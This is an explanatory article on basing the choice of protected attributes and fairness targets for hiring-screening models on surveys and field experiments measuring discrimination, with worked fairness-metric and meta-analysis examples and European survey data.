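# Using surveys of discrimination to choose protected attributes and fairness targets in machine learning

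## The choices made before a fair learning algorithm is trained

Fair machine learning is a branch of computer science that tries to keep automated decisions from treating some groups of people worse than others. A machine learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and applies to new cases, for instance to predict whether a borrower will repay or whether an applicant will do well in a job. Ordinary training aims only to fit the examples well, so if they record unequal treatment, the model tends to reproduce it. A fair learning algorithm also requires some quantity, such as the share of people accepted, to be equal or nearly equal across certain groups.

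An algorithm cannot determine which groups to protect or which fairness target to use, so somebody has to choose both before training it. One proposal is to base these choices on discrimination surveys, meaning any systematic measurement of how employers, landlords, schools or officials treat different groups, whether by questionnaire, field experiment or a review that pools many of these. The surveys would cover the same domain (the area of life, such as hiring or renting) and country as the planned system, and would come before anyone starts building it.

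### A model that ranks job applicants

A company that gets 2,000 applications for a sales job might use a model to rank them, so that its recruiters read only the top-ranked ones. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into four stages: finding candidates, screening them, interviewing and making offers. A ranking model belongs to the screening stage. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many workers in the United States now apply for jobs through AI screeners.

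The company first needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It wants good employees, but its files don't record who is good, so it has to choose a substitute that they do record. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes an employer who settles on sales figures. Another employer might count anyone who is rarely late as good. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that this label could put people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage if they are on average poorer and live further from work, even when they outperform their colleagues in other respects. For tools built on cognitive tests, according to *FairTargetSim* (2024), developers often just ask the employer which current staff it considers good.

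Two more candidates for the label are the scores that hiring managers gave, which *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) considers, and the record of who got the job. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, warn that a hiring record isn't ground truth, because it holds someone's opinion of an applicant rather than a fact, as a blood test would. If those opinions err more often against one group, the labels carry label bias. The label can also change from client to client. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of screening tools in April 2019 and found eight that built assessments from the employer's own data.

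The next choice is the protected attribute, the variable a learning system uses to record a ground of discrimination and compare groups. Lawyers use "grounds" to mean the characteristics on which the law forbids unequal treatment, or on which people suspect it. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) lists the main grounds in European directives as race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality.

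Someone then has to divide the variable into groups. For age, this means choosing where "older" begins. Race and gender also require a choice of groups, though it is less visible. Wang (2025) notes in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that fairness research generally reduces race to Black and White, and gender to man and woman. The company could also protect combinations, such as women from an ethnic minority, but the algorithm would then have fewer applicants in each group to learn from.

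The last decision is the fairness target, the equality between groups that the ranking must reach or approach. To choose one sensibly, the company needs some idea of what it is trying to prevent.

### Discrimination and outcome gaps

Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, imagine an employer who hires 50% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants. This difference in results between groups is an outcome gap, whether it comes from discrimination, a difference in the applications, or both. Discrimination can also occur without an outcome gap. If women send in stronger applications and the employer holds them to a higher standard, the two hiring rates can be identical.

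Discrimination has two legal forms. The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), which covers sex equality at work, including selection criteria and recruitment, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably on grounds of sex than another person is or would be treated in a comparable situation. Žliobaitė turns this into a twin test, in which two people who differ only in gender should receive the same prediction. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The same idea applies to other grounds, as in Žliobaitė's example of a club that demands a driver's licence as identification and so may shut out visually impaired people, who can't have one. In the job ranking, subtracting points for being a woman would be direct discrimination,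 while subtracting points for a career break could be indirect discrimination if women have more such breaks and the job doesn't require an unbroken record.

American law has a similar pair, disparate treatment and disparate impact. For disparate impact the EEOC's guidelines of 1978 supply a rule of thumb, the 4/5 rule, which Raghavan and colleagues explain: an employer may be at risk if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Patty and Penn's employer, at 10% against 50%, is at one fifth. It could still defend itself by showing that its procedure is valid and necessary for the business, so a large gap opens the legal question without settling it. (This part of the law is under pressure. Burrows describes an attack on it by the Trump administration, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency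 was close to dropping decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring.)

Avoiding one form of discrimination can mean committing the other. Patty and Penn recount *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven ignored the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black firefighter had passed and it feared a disparate impact claim. Those who had passed sued for disparate treatment, and the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

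Economists classify discrimination by its motive. Suppose an employer sees each applicant's gender and a score from 0 to 100 on a test that measures skill imperfectly, and hires everyone at or above a threshold. The employer discriminates against women if their threshold is higher than the one for men. In taste-based discrimination, the employer sets the higher threshold out of prejudice against hiring women. In statistical discrimination, which doesn't require prejudice, the employer believes that a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants has the skill and, because the test is imperfect, uses gender as additional evidence about each applicant.

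That belief may reflect a real difference with outside causes, such as past discrimination or unequal incomes. Or the groups may start out the same, and the belief becomes true because women who expect rejection have less reason to acquire the skill. Patty and Penn add that statistical discrimination can harm its victims just as much as discrimination driven by animus. Prejudice and statistical discrimination could both reach the ranking model, the first through labels that prejudiced managers produced and the second through any variable that predicts the label.

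### Four fairness targets

A denotes an applicant's group (0 for men, 1 for women), Y the label (1 for suitable), S the model's score and Ŷ the decision (1 for shortlisted). A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

Demographic parity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity does not depend on the outcome Y, so anyone can check it without trusting the labels. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that this is a serious flaw, because a company could comply by shortlisting the same proportion of men and women while choosing able men and unsuitable women. They also object that when base rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect prediction.

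Equal opportunity, one of the two criteria they offer instead, asks for equal rates of favourable decisions among those who deserve them (equal true positive rates):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalized odds is stricter. It also requires equal false positive rates, so that an unsuitable man and an unsuitable woman have the same chance of slipping through:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

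Calibration concerns the score, and asks that the same score mean the same chance of being suitable in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for every score s

The invented counts below illustrate each target using the same applicants, 100 men and 100 women. Of these, 50 men and 20 women are suitable. For calibration, the model gives only two scores, high and low, and the company shortlists the applicants who score high.

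| Target met | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | What comes out equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 40 (35 suitable, 5 not) | 40 (18 suitable, 22 not) | 40% of each group gets through |
| Equal opportunity | 50 (40 suitable, 10 not) | 24 (16 suitable, 8 not) | 80% of suitable applicants get through |
| Equalized odds | 45 (40 suitable, 5 not) | 24 (16 suitable, 8 not) | 80% of suitable and 10% of unsuitable applicants get through |
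| Calibration | 60 (48 suitable, 12 not) | 20 (16 suitable, 4 not) | 80% of high scorers and 5% of low scorers are suitable |

In these examples the number of women on the shortlist runs from 20 to 40, though the women are the same throughout.

The targets generally conflict when base rates differ. A group's shortlisting rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is its base rate and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Demographic parity and equalized odds can therefore hold together only if p is the same in both groups or TPR equals FPR, which makes the selection random. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. Calibration and equalized odds generally cannot both hold either, a result that Hardt and colleagues credit to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

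Makhlouf and colleagues describe an employer with nine jobs to fill. Twenty men apply, 16 of them qualified, and 20 women apply, two of them qualified. An employer who follows equalized odds makes offers to eight men and one woman. Half the qualified people in each group get an offer, which looks fair on the figures alone. But they worry that over time the men's families will grow richer, their children will get better schooling, and the gap will widen.

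### How developers usually choose

Research papers often leave the protected attribute unspecified. Wang quotes as a common refrain "A represents the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)", and the method that follows is supposed to work for whichever attribute is chosen. In *FairLRF* (2025), the sensitive attribute "can be gender, skin tone, age, etc.", and *MIFair* (2026) calls the selection "context- and application-dependent" before moving on to the mathematics.

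Experiments need actual data, and there the dataset tends to decide. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) sets its six tasks by the sensitive attributes available in three standard datasets: sex and race for Adult (income prediction) and Compas (reoffending), sex and age for Credit. Adult alone appears in 48 of the studies that *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers. Advice to companies can run the same way. The first step in *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) is to determine which features of the training dataset are protected attributes, and a ground that nobody recorded won't turn up in that search. (*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) audits these habits across 142 papers.)

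Division of labour is a respectable argument for leaving A open. Žliobaitė's 2015 survey assumes that legislation defines the protected groups from outside. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, goes further, holding that for machine learning research "it is not essential on which grounds" discrimination occurs, while leaving a place for collaborators from law and social science. That seems fine for proving theorems, but the company with 2,000 applications needs a specific variable, and it can't learn from a legal list of seven grounds which of them lead to discrimination in sales jobs in its country. *Fair Enough?* (2023) treats the choice of attributes as an open problem that fair algorithms still have to resolve.

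Fairness targets often come from custom. *FairLRF* uses equal opportunity and equalized odds, which it describes as widely used in earlier research. Of the 18 vendors in Raghavan and colleagues' sample, three cited the 4/5 rule on their websites and eight only mentioned bias. Regulation gives limited help. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness.

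### The proposal in five premises

Under the survey proposal, the company would first find out whom employers in its country and line of work treat unfairly, and how. It would then use the findings to choose the protected attribute and the fairness target, and to evaluate the finished system. This works only if five assumptions hold.

1. Researchers can measure discrimination in a domain credibly. An outcome gap won't do, since it can have other causes, so the measurement has to isolate the treatment.

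2. Discrimination differs so much between settings that evidence from one cannot stand for another. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) already describes discrimination as specific to a domain, and Wang argues that carrying a method over from one ground to another needs explicit justification. The premise extends this to countries: a finding about ethnicity in German hiring would not license a conclusion about French hiring, or about German renting.

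3. The evidence can show which attributes matter. Wang comes close to this as well, in asking researchers to choose identities and groups according to the context of use. The proposal names a source for that context.

4. The evidence can show which target corrects the wrong. Barr and colleagues hold that no single measure of fairness suits every context, and they offer a flowchart with twelve criteria for choosing one, bias in the data among them. On this premise, a survey could tell the company enough about the unfairness in past hiring to choose between, say, demographic parity and equal opportunity.

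5. Past human discrimination is a guide to what the system will do. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a case that fits, at St George's Hospital Medical School. Human screeners there had turned down applications with grammatical mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often. An automated screener built on those decisions came to link race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance, and the bias persisted after the applicants' English had improved.

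Any of these could fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test. Measurement comes first because the other four depend on it.

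## How discrimination is measured, and which measurements are credible

A claim of direct discrimination depends on comparing how someone was treated with how they would have been treated as a member of another group. A woman who fails to get a sales job can't apply again as a man, so another person has to stand in for the missing case. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, call this person the comparator. Researchers can look for a comparator in existing records or invent one. They can also do without one and ask people what they have experienced or what they think of others.

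### Questionnaires on experienced discrimination

The broadest European questionnaire is part of the Eurobarometer, a series of opinion polls. The polling firm Kantar surveyed 26,404 people in April and May 2023 for the European Commission's *Discrimination in the European Union* (2023), according to Romea.cz, a Czech news site on Roma affairs. Kantar asked them whether they had personally felt discriminated against or experienced harassment in the past 12 months, and on which of a long list of grounds. Just over 21% said they had, up from 15% in 2019, the OECD reports in *The extent and nature of discrimination*. National rates ranged from 10% in Portugal to 38% in Belgium.

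A general sample contains few members of any one minority, so the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) surveys minorities directly. FRA's *EU Survey on Immigrants and Descendants of Immigrants (EU-MIDIS III)* surveyed 16,124 people with roots in North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa, Syria or Türkiye, in 15 member states between October 2021 and September 2022. FRA's *Being Muslim in the EU* (2024) covers the 9,604 respondents who identified as Muslim, and International Business Times UK's *Racism Has Been On The Rise In Europe* reports that 6,752 were of African descent. The newest report from the survey, FRA's *Racism and discrimination create barriers to integration, but most incidents go unreported* (2026), found that 54% of all respondents had experienced racism, based on answers that were four years old at publication.

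FRA's more recent data on Roma and Travellers come from face-to-face interviews in ten EU countries and three candidate countries between June and December 2024 (FRA, 2025). FRA's *Roma and Travellers in the EU* (2025) summarises the answers. Belga News Agency's *Two thirds of LGBTIQ+ people faced humiliation, ridicule or threats at school* covers a larger FRA survey from 2023. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks the general population about discrimination in particular settings, such as looking for housing. Euronews (2025) reports the overall rate for housing.

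| Survey | Sample | Experience reported | Share | Rate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer, 2023 | 26,404 people in the EU | Discrimination or harassment on any ground, past 12 months | 21% | OECD |
| FRA, 2021–22, African descent | 6,752 people in 13 countries | Racial discrimination, past 12 months | 34% | OECD |
| FRA, 2021–22, Muslims | 9,604 people in 13 countries | Racial discrimination, past year | 35% | FRA |
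| FRA, 2023, LGBTIQ people | Over 100,000 people | Discrimination in daily life | 36% | Belga News Agency |
| FRA, 2024, Roma and Travellers | Over 10,000 people in 13 countries | Discrimination when job hunting, renting or seeing a doctor (Roma) | About one in three | FRA |
| Eurostat, 2024 | People aged 16 and over | Discrimination when looking for housing, past five years | 5.9% | Euronews |

One row gives 21% for the general population and another gives 5.9%, and both figures are official. They measure different things, so neither is the overall rate of discrimination in Europe. Surveys with similar questions agree fairly well. The OECD compared several of them for people aged 18 to 64 in the same six countries, and in each survey about a quarter reported discrimination in the past year. This agreement is some evidence that the questionnaires are reliable, but they could all share the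 same error because they all record what people perceive.

People can misjudge whether they have been discriminated against. A rejected job applicant seldom learns whom the employer chose, so she may miss discrimination that occurred or suspect it where there was none. The OECD thinks people more often fail to attribute unfair treatment to discrimination. How often they do so depends on what they know and expect. In Ireland, the share of adults reporting discrimination over the previous two years rose from 12% in 2014 to 17% in 2019, while knowledge of equality rights also grew. The OECD (2025) finds higher reported rates in richer and more diverse regions of the world, probably because people there expect equal treatment and recognise its absence. A low national rate can therefore mean either that people are treated well or that they do not expect to be.

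Comparing two groups within one survey at least keeps the question the same. In Eurostat's *Discrimination in everyday life for people with disabilities* (2026), 9.4% of people with disabilities felt discriminated against in contact with public services, compared with 4.0% of others. The Brussels Times' *Foreign-born face stark discrimination gap in EU housing, public services* reports that 12.5% of people born abroad felt discriminated against in housing, compared with 4.3% of people born in the country. Such gaps suggest where to look more closely, but Eurostat warns that awareness, expectations and the legal context affect comparisons between groups as well as between countries.

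A survey's credibility also depends on its sample. FRA surveyed 1,527 Muslims in Germany and 58 in Ireland. Even a random sample of 58 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and the Irish sample wasn't random, because interviewers filled quotas. The survey also used quotas in Belgium and recruited through social media in the Netherlands. FRA states that the results for these three countries are not representative.

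### Attitude surveys

Attitude surveys measure what people think of others. The European Commission's *Discrimination in the EU* (2024), an infographic on the 2023 Eurobarometer, reports that 69% of EU citizens think lesbian, gay and bisexual people should have the same rights as heterosexual people, and 64% say the equivalent about transgender people. The same poll also measured how widespread people believe discrimination is. For example, more than half thought discrimination against Roma was widespread in their country.

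Attitude surveys don't record actual decisions about anyone. The respondents are a cross-section of the public. Few of them hire staff or let flats, and some will give the answer they think is respectable. A country's recruiters could discriminate even if its citizens are tolerant, or the reverse. Attitude data are a reasonable stopgap where no other data exist, but a company couldn't use them to infer how recruiters treat applicants for a sales job.

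Vignette experiments measure discrimination more directly by asking recruiters to rate invented CVs in a controlled setting. Lippens, Neyt and Baert value them in *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* for uncovering stereotypes, such as the belief that older applicants are behind on technology. However, the recruiters know they are in a study, so they may still give answers they think are socially acceptable.

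### Regressions and outcome tests

A company's own records contain real decisions. From them a researcher can estimate a regression, an equation that splits an outcome gap into a part that goes with recorded differences and a part that doesn't:

outcome = a + b × group + c × qualifications + error

Here b is the gap that remains between people with the same recorded qualifications. Zschirnt and Ruedin (2016), in *Ethnic Discrimination in Hiring Decisions*, note that many researchers prefer to call this gap an "ethnic penalty" rather than discrimination, because they have not observed anybody discriminating. Minority applicants may on average speak the local language less fluently or have fewer useful contacts. If the records leave out these differences, b includes their effect and overstates the discrimination.

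b can also be too small. Álvarez and Ruggieri imagine a university that grants tenure purely on the number of publications. It turns down Clara, a mother with 12 papers, and Mike, who also has 12. Vincent has 18 and gets tenure. Next to Mike, Clara has no complaint. But research on academic careers shows that parenthood costs mothers more working time than fathers, and if it cost Clara about six papers, Vincent is arguably the better comparator. Álvarez and Ruggieri describe Mike as the comparator "with all else equal" and Vincent as the one "with the appropriate adjustments being made", and they don't insist that either is always right. A researcher who controls for publications has in effect chosen Mike. In the sales company, controlling for career breaks would likewise hide any indirect discrimination that works through career breaks.

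Outcome tests, an idea usually credited to the economist Gary Becker, compare how successful applicants from different groups fare after they are selected. If the women a company hired do better in the job than the men it hired, the company may have held women to a higher standard. An advantage of the test is that researchers don't need to know everything the recruiter knew.

The outcome test can mislead because it compares averages across everyone hired, while the bar concerns only those who barely clear it. Suppose a company hires everyone with at least a 60% chance of doing well, men and women alike. Half the men it hires have a 60% chance and half have a 90% chance, so 75% of them do well. The women it hires all have a 65% chance, so 65% do well. The test would wrongly indicate that men faced a higher bar. It can also miss statistical discrimination entirely, since an employer whose belief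 about women is accurate may end up with equal success rates at the margin. The test also relies on records of who did well, so it is subject to the label bias in managers' ratings.

### Correspondence experiments

Field experiments are meant to supply the missing comparator. According to Zschirnt and Ruedin, researchers in the United Kingdom devised them in the 1960s to rule out other explanations for unequal results. Early versions often sent actors to apply in person. Correspondence experiments use fictitious written applications, which give the researcher more control. The researcher finds real vacancies, writes equivalent applications, randomly assigns each one a signal of the ground being tested (usually a name), sends them and counts the favourable replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in replies larger than chance would produce must come from the name.

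Suppose a team applies for sales jobs with 1,000 applications under majority names and 1,000 under minority names. Employers send 240 favourable replies to the majority applicants and 168 to the minority applicants, so the reply rates are 24% and 16.8%. The positive response ratio (PRR) divides the rate of the tested group by the rate of the comparison group:

PRR = 0.168 / 0.24 = 0.70

Minority applicants thus got 30% fewer favourable replies. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment. To express the uncertainty, researchers take the natural logarithm, because ratios are lopsided: half as many replies is 0.5 and twice as many is 2, but their logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, lie equally far from zero. Here ln 0.70 = −0.357. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment*, give the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, as

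SE = √(1/y_T − 1/n_T + 1/y_C − 1/n_C)

where y is the number of favourable replies, n the number of applications, T the tested group and C the comparison group. With the counts above,

SE = √(1/168 − 1/1000 + 1/240 − 1/1000) = 0.090

The 95% interval on the log scale is −0.357 ± 1.96 × 0.090, or −0.533 to −0.180. Converting back gives a ratio between about 0.59 and 0.84. Equal treatment, a ratio of 1, lies well outside the interval, so chance is a poor explanation. But the penalty could still be anywhere from about 16% to 41%.

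Smaller experiments give much less precise estimates. With 125 applications per group and the same reply rates (30 and 21 favourable replies), the ratio is again 0.70, but the standard error rises to 0.25 and the interval runs from 0.42 to 1.15. The team could not exclude equal treatment, or even a slight preference for the minority.

The ratio doesn't show how high the reply rates are, since rates of 90% and 63% would also give 0.70. The formula treats the two sets of replies as independent. If each employer gets both applications, the replies tend to match, because some employers reply to everyone and others to nobody, and the formula then usually overstates the uncertainty.

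### Pooling experiments and correcting for publication bias

One experiment covers a few occupations in one place, so researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. Zschirnt and Ruedin pooled 738 tests from 43 studies in 18 countries. Devos and colleagues analyze 2,928 results from hiring and renting experiments published between 2000 and 2024.

The basic step is to average the logarithms of the ratios, weighting each study by 1/SE². Suppose a second team finds a ratio of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.18, twice that of the first. The second study gets a quarter of the first's weight, so the weights are 80% and 20%. The average logarithm is 0.8 × (−0.357) + 0.2 × (−0.105) = −0.306, which converts back to a ratio of 0.74. The pooled standard error is 0.081, smaller than either study's own.

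This assumes that both teams measured the same thing, which they usually didn't. One may have tested Turkish names in Hamburg and the other Moroccan names in Rotterdam. Devos and colleagues therefore let the true ratio vary by study, tested group, country and year, and estimate how much it varies. They also use partial pooling, in which estimates based on little data also draw on the other results. This makes the estimates more stable, but the estimate for a country with two small experiments will depend a good deal on experiments from elsewhere.

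Measured discrimination can also change because researchers change what they test, even if actual discrimination stays the same. Lippens, Neyt and Baert describe an apparent fall in ethnic discrimination in European hiring experiments between 2005 and 2020. A change in which applicants researchers tested explained the entire fall. The later experiments included fewer applicants of Middle Eastern and North African origin, who face larger penalties, and more of European and Turkish origin.

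Publication bias is a different problem. A small experiment that finds a large gap makes a better paper than a small experiment that finds nothing, and some of the latter may stay in a drawer. The published average then exaggerates. Nobody can count the missing studies, but they leave a trace, because among the studies that do appear, the imprecise ones will tend to show larger gaps. Devos and colleagues check for this as follows:

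1. They fit a line through the results, with the log ratio on one axis and the standard error on the other, while holding the country, year and other features constant.
2. They extend the line to a standard error of zero. This estimates what an enormous study, with no chance error, would find.
3. If that estimate differs from equal treatment at the 10% significance level, they repeat the exercise with the square of the standard error, which tends to give a better corrected figure. Otherwise they keep the first estimate.

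For race and ethnicity, the slope was −0.42 and clearly different from zero. With that slope, an experiment with 125 applications per group would give a ratio about 10% lower than an enormous experiment would, and one with 1,000 per group would give a ratio about 4% lower. The slopes for the other four grounds were also negative, but chance could account for them. The lack of a clear slope is weak reassurance for social origin, which had only 101 results.

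The main conclusions of Devos and colleagues held after the correction, though the extra ethnic penalty in hiring compared with renting was 7% in the corrected model and about 15% in the main one (the two models also differ in other respects). The correction is also hard to interpret, because small studies might find larger gaps even if no studies are missing from the literature, since their designers may have picked the groups and jobs where they expected discrimination.

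### Objections to correspondence experiments

The most technical objection comes from Heckman and Siegelman (1993), to whom Zschirnt and Ruedin refer their readers. Employers care about qualities that a CV doesn't record, such as patience with difficult customers. Even if two groups have the same average of these qualities, one group may vary more than the other, or employers may believe it does. Suppose an application succeeds when the applicant's recorded and unrecorded qualities together exceed a threshold. If the CV falls somewhat short of that threshold, applicants from the more varied group have an advantage, because more of them have enough unrecorded quality to make up the difference.

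A difference in spread between the groups could produce the whole gap in the worked example. If the unrecorded part follows a normal curve, reply rates of 24% and 16.8% put the bar 0.71 standard deviations above the typical majority application and 0.96 above the typical minority one. The same bar for everyone would give both rates if the minority's spread were 0.73 times the majority's. If the researchers instead sent stronger CVs, as far above the bar as the old ones were below it, the same spreads would give reply rates of 76% for the majority and 83% for the minority, and the experiment would seem to show discrimination against the majority. So the result could depend on how strong the researchers made their invented applicants.

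Neumark (2012) developed a correction for the difference in spread between the groups. The researcher sends CVs of varying quality in both groups and measures how strongly employers' replies respond to quality. In a group with a narrower spread, the same improvement in a CV moves the applicant ahead of more competitors, so the response is stronger. If an extra year of experience raises the response by 0.100 on the normal-curve scale for the majority and by 0.136 for the minority, the minority's spread is 0.100 / 0.136, or about 0.74, times the majority's. The researcher can then remove the effect of the spread and check whether a penalty remains. This method requires an experiment that deliberately varied CV quality, and it assumes that employers value the extra year equally in both groups.

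A second reply to the Heckman–Siegelman argument is legal. An employer who answers only one of two equivalent CVs because of a belief about how much each group varies has still treated someone less favourably on a protected ground. The argument therefore weakens claims about motive, and predictions for applicants with better or worse CVs, more than it weakens the finding that employers treated these applicants unequally.

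Zschirnt and Ruedin point out that a name used to signal ethnicity may also suggest a social class, and that employers may associate it with the wrong ethnic group. If employers were reacting to class, the experiment measured class discrimination rather than ethnic discrimination. Researchers can limit these problems by asking a panel beforehand what each name suggests, using many names per group, or varying the signal of class separately.

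Other attributes are harder to signal in isolation. Lippens, Neyt and Baert explain that experimenters usually convey sexual orientation through membership of a gay and lesbian organisation, so an employer might object to the activism rather than the orientation. A name that signals a Muslim applicant generally signals an ethnic origin too. With disability, the researchers may not know enough about the job to be sure that the applicant could do it, so some refusals may be legitimate.

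Correspondence experiments also stop at the first reply, and how much discrimination they miss is uncertain. Zschirnt and Ruedin cite an estimate that the first step may account for up to 90% of the discrimination measured. Lippens, Neyt and Baert, drawing on later work, report that ethnic discrimination almost triples by the interview stage, and that the amount at screening only weakly predicts the amount at later stages. The newer finding seems safer to plan with. The missing later stages matter less for the company with 2,000 applications, because its model only screens applicants. They would matter a lot if the label were who got the job, because that also depends on what happened in the interviews.

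The experiments also cover only some kinds of jobs. Most use entry-level positions advertised online, which leaves out senior posts and jobs people get through acquaintances. Nearly all the jobs are in North America and Europe.

Correspondence experiments detect direct discrimination but almost no indirect discrimination, because the paired applications match. They always make what Álvarez and Ruggieri describe as the comparison of Clara with Mike, so a neutral rule affects both applicants alike. If an employer rejects everyone with a career break, a man and a woman with the same break are both rejected, and the ratio is 1, however many more women have such breaks in real life.

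In guidance on monitoring racism, the OECD says field experiments have strong potential for measuring discrimination but aren't feasible in schools or for promotions at work. Researchers can't, for example, place a fictitious pupil in a classroom for a year. They can therefore measure discrimination most credibly at first contact in hiring and renting. Elsewhere, developers will often have to rely on regressions and questionnaires, which warrant less confidence.

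### When reports and experiments disagree

Germany is a documented case. Among the 13 countries in FRA's survey of people of African descent, Germany, Austria and Finland had the highest rates of reported discrimination, according to International Business Times UK. In hiring experiments, Lippens, Neyt and Baert place Germany and the Netherlands at the bottom of Europe for ethnic discrimination. (For Finland the two methods agree, since it is among the highest on both.)

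Several things could explain the German result. FRA asked one minority about every area of life, including housing and the police, while the experiments average over various minorities and measure only the first reply to a job application. German employers ask for unusually full application files, which may leave them less reason to guess from a name. Awareness probably matters too, as the OECD links increased reporting of racism in Germany to the growing media attention it has received since 2010–11. None of this makes the FRA respondents wrong, since they were describing more than the experiments measure.

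Survey reports and hiring experiments differ even more sharply on age. In the 2023 Eurobarometer, nearly 33% of people under 35 reported discrimination on some ground, twice the 16% among people aged 55 and over. In hiring experiments, however, older applicants receive about 34% fewer favourable replies than younger ones. The OECD suggests that older people may play down their experiences or read the questions differently, and many of them are no longer looking for work. The mismatch is milder for sex. More women (25%) than men (18%) reported discrimination, but hiring experiments find no average penalty for women.

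A company that relied only on the Eurobarometer might decide to protect young applicants from discrimination by its ranking model, even though the evidence on hiring indicates that older applicants need protection more. For decisions about a specific domain, experiments in that domain should carry more weight than people's reports of discrimination in life generally. Questionnaires are still useful for studying what experiments can't test, and for identifying grounds of discrimination that nobody has thought to test.

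### A checklist for credibility

A developer can put five questions to any discrimination survey before relying on it.

1. **Does the design isolate the cause?** Random assignment of the signal does. A regression does so only if the controls include everything relevant and nothing that discrimination itself produced. A questionnaire records a belief about the cause.

2. **Whom does the sample represent?** For a questionnaire this means random selection from the whole group, which FRA did not have in Belgium, Ireland or the Netherlands. For an experiment it means the employers and vacancies, and a developer building a tool for senior posts should be wary of results from entry-level ones.

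3. **Do the place and date fit?** The date that counts is that of the fieldwork. FRA's report of November 2026 describes 2021 and 2022. With a pooled estimate, it is worth asking how many of the experiments took place in the country concerned.

4. **How large is the uncertainty?** A ratio of 0.70 without an interval could come from 2,000 applications or 250. A pooled figure should also come with a check for publication bias and some measure of how much the results vary between studies.

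5. **Do the groups match the way the affected people define themselves?** FRA's 2022 survey identified immigrants and their descendants by country of birth, their own or a parent's, so a grandchild of Turkish immigrants whose parents were both born in Germany falls outside it. FRA's *Survey on Minorities and Discrimination in EU (2016)* let members of ethnic minorities identify themselves. Eurostat approximates disability by asking whether a health problem has limited someone's usual activities for at least six months, which will include people who would never call themselves disabled. In a correspondence experiment the employer's reading of a name defines the group. That suits the study of how employers behave, but the developer then has to check that the people employers take for members of a group are roughly the people its protected attribute will record.

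## How discrimination varies with the ground, the domain and the country

If premise 2 is wrong and a finding from one setting applies to others, developers could save a lot of work by using one worldwide figure for each ground. There are now enough correspondence experiments on hiring and renting to test whether findings apply across settings.

### Ten grounds in hiring

*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) pools 306 experiments published between 2005 and 2020, with more than 900,000 fictitious applications. It covers ten grounds on which American federal or state law forbids unequal treatment. The table gives the positive response ratio for each. The 95% interval is for the average over all experiments, while the prediction interval is the range in which about 95% of new experiments should fall.

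| Ground | Experiments | Ratio | 95% interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 13 | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 3.23 |
| Age | 19 | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.69 | 0.35 to 1.04 |
| Physical appearance | 9 | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.84 | 0.26 to 1.52 |
| Race and national origin | 143 | 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.70 | 0.37 to 1.18 |
| Religion | 21 | 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.81 | 0.35 to 1.38 |
| Sexual orientation | 12 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.96 | 0.23 to 2.15 |
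| Wealth | 7 | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Marital status | 4 | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.97 | 0.79 to 0.995 |
| Military service | 4 | 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.28 | 0.55 to 1.81 |
| Gender and motherhood | 72 | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.09 | 0.65 to 1.63 |

The prediction intervals are the more useful column for testing premise 2. The average ethnic penalty is known to within a few percentage points, but the next experiment on ethnicity could plausibly find anything from 63% fewer replies to 18% more. For disability, the range is so wide that the average is almost no help in predicting the result in a new setting.

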